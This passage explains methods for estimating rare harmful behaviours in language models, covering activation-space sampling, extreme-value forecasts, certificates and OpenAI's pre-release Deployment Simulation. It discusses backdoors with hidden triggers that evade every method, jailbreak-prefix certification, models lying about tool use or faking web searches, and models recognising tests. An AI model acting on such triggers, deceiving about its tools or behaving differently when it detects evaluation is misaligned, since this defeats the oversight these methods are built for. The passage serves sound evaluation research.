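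The 4.3 billion combinations contain much less information than 4.3 billion real inputs would. The estimate depends on the counts of 20 and 50. Even if the method's main assumption is correct, these counts alone give the estimate a relative error of about 26%.

### Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent

The assumption is that a and b are independent, meaning that the value of one provides no information about the other. Whitening only removes correlation, which measures whether one part tends to rise or fall steadily with the other. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is always a². The correlation is zero because b is 1 whether a is −1 or 1, but a determines b completely. Recombining the values would give a = 0 and b = 1 in two ninths of the pairs, although that combination never occurs.

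Uncorrelated parts of the activations would also be independent if the activations had a joint Gaussian distribution. But language models' activations have heavy tails and a few coordinates with extreme values, so whitening can leave the parts strongly dependent.

This can make the estimate too high or too low. In the example with 1,000 successful combinations, suppose the 20 inputs with a large a are all in French and the 50 with a suitable b are all in English. If no real input has both, the true rate is zero. Suppose instead that one prompt in a million is of a kind that always produces both. The true rate is then at least four times the estimate, and a sample of 65,536 inputs would contain no such prompt 94% of the time. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

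The error can be far larger when an estimate multiplies many probabilities. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is 10^-40. If a single cause activates all 20 on one input in a million, the true probability is 10^34 times higher, although the correlation between any two features is only about 0.0001. Random noise in a correlation measured from 65,536 samples is about 40 times larger than this correlation.

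### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), published in July 2026, replaces QLD's recombination with stages of rising severity. It also starts by whitening activations from ordinary inputs, then fits a Student-t distribution to the coordinates. It uses the fitted distribution π(u) as the prior over activations, in place of the true distribution of activations under the reference distribution.

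The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the behavior occurs when the score rises above zero. The stages work as in subset simulation, but the chains move through activations by Langevin steps and follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule for π:

u′ = u + h ∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ

Here h is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. The gradient comes from the prior, not the score, so it pulls the activations toward typical values while the thresholds force them toward the target token.

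Working with activations, which can change gradually, avoids several difficulties of searching through prompts. It doesn't require knowing p(x) for individual prompts, backpropagating through the whole model, or finding a prompt that would produce the final activations.

The method estimates the behavior's probability under the fitted prior, so if the prior is wrong, more samples only make the wrong answer more precise. In tuning tests, versions with a Gaussian prior had a median error score 5.12 times that of matching versions with a Student-t prior. Even with the Student-t prior, some estimates for strings of hexadecimal characters were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced these underestimates to the shape of the prior's tails, since the chains seemed to mix well enough. Repeated runs on the same token gave similar results, so an evaluator who checked only for consistency would miss the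 bias.

The prior also treats the whitened coordinates as independent, so GA-AMLS keeps a version of QLD's assumption, but as an explicit formula that an evaluator can test and replace. Both methods may also count activations that no prompt can produce. If half of the estimated probability comes from such activations, removing them would halve the estimate.

The tests covered only Wu and Hilton's small models, random inputs and single-token behaviors. To apply GA-AMLS to a behavior such as falsely claiming to have a human body, an evaluator would need a score, computable from activations, that predicts what the model will write over many tokens.

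### Calculating a probability without running the model

QLD and GA-AMLS still run the model on ordinary inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network, without drawing any samples. For example, if a unit receives a number z from a standard Gaussian distribution and outputs z when it is positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 samples would give an error of about 0.006.

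In a larger network, the distributions become too complicated to describe exactly, so the method summarizes them with cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian shape. The method can calculate exactly how each multiplication by a weight matrix changes the cumulants, but it has to approximate the effect of each nonlinear step. Tracking higher cumulants makes the result more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

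The test used simple networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. The rare event was an output above a fixed threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near 1.8 in a million with a relative error under 30%. Plain Monte Carlo with the same computation would find an instance only about 1% of the time. The method did better than the alternatives for probabilities down to roughly 2 in 100 million.

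The guarantees hold only for random networks, because training creates connections between values that the approximations can miss. The Alignment Research Center describes a network whose first layer passes on the input x and h(x), the result of a complicated yes-or-no calculation. The second layer calculates h(x) again and checks whether the two results match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time may treat the results as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match. If a behavior required 40 separate such matches, it would occur on every input, but the estimate would be about one in a trillion.

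Progress on trained networks has been limited. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the center would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of random sampling by analyzing the weights. The small language models that Xun and colleagues sampled have nearly two million times as many parameters.

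### Forecasting the highest elicitation probability

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment. This doesn't require the model's internal activity. Their method can predict that a prompt in deployment will trigger the behavior half the time, even when every prompt in the test triggers it less than 1% of the time. By contrast, Angell and colleagues' formula for the worst of n new requests relies on the measured distribution, so it can't predict a value higher than any in the test.

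The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent draws tends toward one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type. The probability that a Gumbel variable exceeds ψ is

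S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For high scores, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − exp(−ε) is approximately ε. Therefore

log S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β

which is a straight line. This describes the maximum of a group of m prompts. The chance that the maximum exceeds a very high score is about m times the chance that a single prompt does, so the line for single prompts has the same slope and a different μ.

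To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set S(ψ) to 1/n for single prompts. This gives ψ = μ + β log n. Converting back to probabilities gives

−log p = e^(−μ) · n^(−β)

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, 10^(−β). Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They support their choice of a Gumbel distribution by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error falls along a similar line as computation increases.

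### A worked forecast

Suppose an evaluator measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts. On the fitted line, one prompt in 100 exceeds 0.0058% and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.1%. The values of −log p are 9.76 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by about 0.71, which means that β is 0.15. Continuing the line gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Score ψ | −log p | Forecast of highest elicitation probability |
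|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.28 | 9.76 | 0.0058% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.59 | 4.89 | 0.75% |
| 100,000 | −1.24 | 3.46 | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.90 | 2.45 | 8.6% |

Extending the same line to a threshold of 50% gives a behavior frequency of about one in 4.5 billion, but that threshold is far beyond the data.

Small changes in the slope change the forecast a lot. With only ten points, an error of a third in β would not be unusual. If the line still passed through the value for 100 prompts, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.75% with a β of 0.10 and 8.6% with a β of 0.20.

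The real maximum also varies by chance. Even if the line were exactly right, the highest value among n prompts would exceed the forecast about 63% of the time, because the forecast is the level that one prompt in n exceeds on average.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The target behavior was one fixed sentence per topic, so a single run gave its exact probability. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. This method depends mostly on typical queries rather than the most dangerous ones.

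The table also covers the chance of at least one instance when each query gets one response and a test in which models with different instructions chose between an acceptable and a misaligned action. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability: average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
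| Highest elicitation probability: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behavior frequency, from 1,000 queries: average error | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one instance, from 1,000 queries: average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behavior frequency for misaligned actions: average error | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report that the share was 86% in tests that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, though, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of those.

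The average error in forecasting the maximum among 10,000 queries fell from 2.15 with tests of 100 queries to 1.29 with tests of 1,000. The log-normal method barely improved, since more data about typical queries doesn't correct its assumption about the extreme ones.

In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the behavior had no fixed wording, so the researchers estimated its probability by sampling 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. They sampled 500 per query when fewer than ten queries showed the behavior, because an estimated probability of zero has a score of minus infinity and can't be used to fit the line. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

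### When the line doesn't continue

The forecast assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because the same model wrote both sets with the same instructions. Real attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not study either kind of change, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test.

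It also assumes that the test contains the kind of prompt that will matter most in deployment. In the goblin example, a test of 1,000 prompts may well contain no bedtime story. The ten highest elicitation probabilities are then almost always all one in a million, so the evaluator would forecast one in a million for any number of prompts. But a deployment with a million prompts would probably include a dungeon request, which has an elicitation probability of 90%.

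If the test contains one bedtime story, the highest value is 1% and the next nine are still one in a million. Fitting a line to these ten points gives a forecast maximum of about 95% for a million prompts, which is close to the truth only by luck. For 10,000 prompts the forecast is about 36%, but the true maximum would almost always be 1%. The goblins come from separate kinds of prompt, so there is no smooth trend to fit. Plotting the highest scores can reveal a jump like this if the test includes prompts on both sides of it.

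A hidden trigger makes the jump impossible to observe beforehand. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If an evaluator tests this model with prompts that contain no sign of that year, each method misses the trigger for a different reason. The methods also miss other things.

| Method | Why it can miss the 2032 trigger | Another failure it can miss |
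|---|---|---|
| Gaussian baseline | The bell curve describes only the model's ordinary behavior | A token whose logit has heavier tails than a bell curve |
| QLD | It can only recombine parts of activations in the sample | A rare kind of prompt that produces both necessary parts together |
| GA-AMLS | The prior gives almost no probability to activity that never appears in the sample | Several coordinates that become extreme together |
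| Cumulant propagation | Its approximations may lose track of the mechanism that detects the date | Calculations that depend on each other across layers |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | The highest elicitation probabilities come from a model that is behaving normally | A kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test |

Hilton argues that methods based on a model's internals are more promising for this problem than those based only on its responses. The mechanism that detects the date is present in the weights even when no prompt activates it, so a good enough analysis could account for it. Of the methods in the table, only cumulant propagation works from the weights alone, and it has no guarantees for trained networks. An evaluator who suspects a date trigger can add prompts set in 2032 to the test, but only the key holder could write the prompts needed to test for a signature backdoor.

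## Checking the estimates against known and later measured rates

Reweighting, splitting and extrapolation can give very different estimates for the same behavior, and the estimates alone don't show which one is right. If the behavior is fairly common, an evaluator can compare them with the rate from plain sampling. A developer can also record a forecast before releasing the model and compare it with the rate measured afterward.

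### What plain sampling can confirm

Suppose the behavior appears in k of n independent runs. The exact 95% binomial interval (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) runs from the rate at which k or more hits would have a 2.5% probability to the rate at which k or fewer hits would have that probability.

| Hits in 10,000 runs | 95% interval, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18 |
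| 100 | 81 to 122 |

With no hits, the lower limit is zero, and an evaluator who wants only an upper limit can assign the whole 5% error probability to it. If each run has probability p of a hit, the chance of no hits in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. No hits in 10,000 runs therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit is often zero for rare harms, and that the limits can jump as samples are added. If the first 9,999 runs produce no harm and the next one does, the upper limit rises from 3.0 to 4.7 in 10,000. An evaluator who stops sampling whenever the limit looks good can't claim 95% confidence, so evaluators should fix the number of runs in advance.

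The runs also need independent inputs. Suppose 2% of the prompts in the reference distribution always trigger the behavior and the rest never do. If the evaluator samples 100 prompts and runs each one 100 times, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains no triggering prompts. None of the 10,000 responses would then show the behavior, although its true rate is 2%.

A small direct test can expose a serious underestimate, but it can't confirm a low estimate. Two hits in 10,000 runs would contradict an estimate of 1 in a million, because at that rate the chance of two or more hits is about 1 in 20,000. No hits would leave the estimate unchecked. For this reason, Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy for RareTrap only in the range where they could compare it with plain sampling.

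### Certificates over a stated distribution

Some researchers call such an interval a certificate when it comes with a formal description of the inputs it covers. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) certified models for biased responses over distributions of prompts. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to conversations.

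The method starts with a set of queries related to a harmful goal and links those with similar meanings. A program draws a sequence of these queries and sends them to the target model one at a time, and a judge checks whether any response achieves the goal. Repeating this with independent sequences gives a 95% interval for the probability of a harmful conversation.

The simplest distribution picks queries at random. Another follows links between related queries, and one version of it always ends on a query close to the goal. A third adapts to the target model, tending to move toward the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal. The program can also add a jailbreak prefix to a query. The lower limit on risk reached 70% for the worst model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier had the lowest risk, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest.

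A fixed benchmark of 20 conversations with five queries each covers 20 sequences, but recombining its 100 queries gives 10 billion five-query sequences. Although the evaluator runs only a small sample of these, the interval applies to the average over all of them.

The interval doesn't apply outside the stated distribution. An attacker may use queries that aren't in the set, and ordinary users seldom ask such questions. The interval also doesn't limit the worst case, since the average can be very low even if one sequence works every time. It also depends on the judge's verdicts being correct. With the adaptive distribution, two models face different sequences because they refuse different queries, so their intervals compare them under the same procedure but not on the same conversations.

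Wang and colleagues interpret a lower limit of 40% to mean that at least 40% of the possible sequences can trigger a harmful response. That follows only if all sequences are equally likely. If one sequence had half the probability and triggered a harmful response, it alone would produce a rate of 50%.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the number of responses a model will give before an unsafe one. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but guarantees of this type still require new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts.

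### Scoring estimates that span many orders of magnitude

To compare estimation methods, researchers apply them to many behaviors with known rates and average the errors. Ordinary squared error is a poor choice for this because it can give more weight to far less serious mistakes. If the true rate is 10^-9 and the estimate is 10^-6, the estimate is 1,000 times too high, but the squared error is only about 10^-12. If the true rate is 10^-5 and the estimate is twice that, the squared error is 10^-10, which is 100 times larger.

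Wu and Hilton use a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true rate p to the estimate p̂. It is based on a measure that Itakura and Saito introduced in 1968 for speech analysis:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. If the estimate is ten times too low, p/p̂ is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, almost five times the loss for an estimate that is ten times too high, where p/p̂ is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4.

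Squared error in the logarithm penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally when they are off by the same factor, but it favors the wrong estimate when the evaluator is uncertain. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-9. The chance that the next response shows the behavior is the average of the two, about 5 × 10^-6, and reporting this number minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The expected squared error in the logarithm is lowest at 10^-7, which is 50 times too low.

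The Itakura–Saito loss fails when a method returns an estimate of zero, because p/p̂ is then infinite. One zero among 256 behaviors makes the average infinite, no matter how good the other 255 estimates are.

### Fits that require the true rates

Wu and Hilton avoid the infinite losses by adjusting each estimate x before scoring it:

adjusted estimate = a·x^c + b

Here, a corrects a constant factor, c stretches or compresses the range of estimates, and b replaces zeros with a small positive number. The three values are chosen to minimize the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. To limit overfitting, each token is scored using a formula fitted only to the other tokens.

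After this adjustment, the average losses across the three models were 1.4 to 1.9 for the two importance-sampling methods and 1.7 to 2.2 for QLD, which recombines parts of the model's activations. Using the same best-fitting estimate for every token gave losses of 2.5 to 2.6. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low.

An evaluator studying a new behavior wouldn't know the true rates this adjustment requires. Fitting the formula to more common behaviors might help, but Parulekar and Liu found that QLD overestimates the rarest tokens the most, so a correction fitted to common behaviors would probably leave part of the error.

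The adjustment also affects which method looks best. With it, the Markov-chain method had the lowest loss of any method for strings of hexadecimal characters on the one-layer model. When Parulekar and Liu scored unadjusted estimates for the same kind of input, using a loss that allows zeros, the Markov chain had a loss of 118, compared with 53 for QLD. They also fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate, which may explain part of the reversal.

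### Choosing the cost of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate:

loss = p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = p̂

The integral runs from the true rate to the estimate and adds up the distance from the true rate, weighted by (t + ε)^(−α). This weight emphasizes errors at low rates, more strongly when α is larger. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at zero. With γ = 0, the factor in front of the integral makes the loss for a given relative error nearly the same at every true rate. A positive γ gives rarer behaviors extra weight. With α = 2 and ε = γ = 0, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss.

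| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 | 4,900 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 41 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes errors in both directions equally. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use there, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 if the true rate is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5. A smaller ε would increase this penalty, but they report that changing ε by four orders of magnitude didn't change the ranking of the methods.

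Changing α can change the ranking. Suppose method A's estimates are always ten times too high, while method B's are exactly right half the time and 20 times too low otherwise. At α = 1.5, B is slightly better, with an average loss of 2.7 against 3.0 for A. At α = 2, A is much better, with an average loss of 1.4 against 8.0 for B.

Parulekar and Liu found the same kind of reversal between QLD and their own method, GA-AMLS, which moves through activations in stages. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest average loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Losses also varied widely between inputs. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS had a loss of 28 for names in Python code, compared with 93 for QLD, but its loss for hexadecimal strings was 273, compared with QLD's 66.

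For the rarest tokens, part of the measured loss comes from the reference rates, which have a relative error of about 48% at a rate of 10^-9. This is small compared with the methods' own errors, which are often a factor of ten or more.

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. But at α = 3 and γ = 0, the loss for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, no matter how extreme it is. A method that answered "1%" for every rare behavior would therefore beat one whose estimates were three times too high half the time and three times too low the other half, because the second method's average loss is 1.1. An auditor who uses such a setting should also check that the estimates distinguish rarer behaviors from more common ones.

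### Forecasting rates before a release

These comparisons use small models, for which researchers can measure the true rates. For a commercial model, the developer can make a forecast and wait. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe in detail:

1. Sample conversations from the current model's traffic and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. What remains is called a prefix.
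2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Grade the responses with a fixed grading prompt for each known kind. The share that shows the behavior is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real responses in the same way and compare.

This is plain Monte Carlo with recent traffic as the reference distribution. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of behavior. The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release and revised them after it, but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

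The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of a change right. The main baseline was OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which covers only categories of disallowed content. In these categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0% on these prompts, so they couldn't predict any change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

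The forecast rates were usually close too. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, although some errors were much larger. The table gives five of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
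| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low and was in the wrong direction.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model (p = 0.66). It had the better score in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is a very good forecast, and a simulation can only add error. But a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change.

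The result also depends on the scoring rule. Williams and colleagues used the binomial log-likelihood, which for rare behaviors is equivalent to α = 1 without the adjustment for rarity. It penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, and common behaviors such as fabricated facts dominate the average. When the Itakura–Saito loss is applied to the published rates, the previous rate also has a lower average loss than the simulation, 0.37 against 1.04. But calculator hacking accounts for 80% of the simulation's total loss, and without that category the simulation has the lower average, 0.21 against 0.33.

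The advantage over challenging prompts is also less certain for exact rates than for directions. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the baseline, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. They advise against treating this result as confirmed.

Some categories had no hits in a sample, which would make the error infinite. Williams and colleagues therefore add half a hit to every count and one to the number of samples, so no hits in 200,000 responses becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. Unlike Wu and Hilton's fit, this adjustment doesn't require the true rates, so a developer can make it before a release. But when a category has no hits, the estimate depends only on the size of the sample.

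### How rare a new behavior can be

According to a retrospective test, the automated search in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out any new kind with a rate above 2.86 per 100,000.

The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000, about seven times lower than the limit of 2.86 per 100,000. The limit is higher because it is based on the assumption that the search reliably notices a behavior only if it occurs at least ten times, and because it allows for up to ten new kinds of behavior at once. At 2.86 per 100,000, a behavior would occur about 20 times on average and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. With ten such behaviors, the chance of missing any is at most 5%. The calculation still depends on the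 assumption about the search, which has been tested on only one real case, calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior.

For the forecasts, OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Errors from the environment and from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic after the release. The ratio of the forecast to the measured rate then splits into two factors:

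forecast / measured = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / measured)

The first factor compares two simulations with different prompts. The second compares a simulation with real use on the same kind of prompts, so it measures the effect of the environment. The factors can offset each other. If the old prompts inflated a behavior's rate by a factor of 1.6 and the environment halved it, the forecast would be only 20% too low.

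The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software used for real traffic, and they have since fixed this difference. A developer can look for such problems before a release by simulating the current model on its own traffic, where the real rates are already known.

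Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate test with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation of each session from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

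### Whether the model can tell

Deployment Simulation may also make models less likely to recognize tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluations. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. In 0.018% of cases in real traffic, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment. The rate was between 1.2% and 26.8% in traditional alignment tests, and within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate in simulated conversations.

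In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model would instead continue conversations containing an older model's replies, and it might detect the difference in style. The test also covered ordinary chats, not long tasks with simulated tools.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't sample OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In comparisons of two GPT-5 models, the forecasts correctly identified the one with the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

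Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a judge that sees only a confident answer can't detect the uncertainty in the reasoning.

Public data may be more useful for ranking models than for predicting rates. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misaligned behavior in responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 models with published scores from the auditing tool Petri, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses artificial scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure common failures, such as made-up facts. The agreement would then be weak evidence about rare and dangerous ones.

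### What to report with an estimate

A number such as "1.1 goblins per 100,000 responses" is hard to use without the details in this invented example:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution | English prompts of up to 200 tokens from a named language model, one response each at the default settings |
| Judge | A named model with a published rubric; two people confirmed every flagged response; recall was 94% on 200 known cases |
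| Method | Importance sampling from a trained prompt generator, with 10% of prompts from the reference distribution |
| Interval | 0.7 to 1.6 per 100,000, from 20 complete repetitions with new random seeds |
| Zero estimates | 3 of the 20 repetitions returned zero, and the average includes them |
| Range validated | Within a factor of two of plain sampling for eight behaviors with rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000 |

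The interval should come from repeating the whole procedure, including any training. It accounts only for random variation between repetitions, not for error from kinds of prompt that every repetition misses.

Leaving out repetitions that return zero would bias the average upward. If four in five return zero and the overall average is correct, the rest average five times the true rate. An estimate of zero also needs an upper limit from plain sampling.

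The validated range is the easiest item to overlook, because estimation methods are most useful for behaviors too rare to check. If the comparisons stop at 1 in 50,000, an estimate of 1 in a billion assumes the method stays accurate more than four orders of magnitude below the lowest rate checked, and the evaluator should say so next to the estimate.
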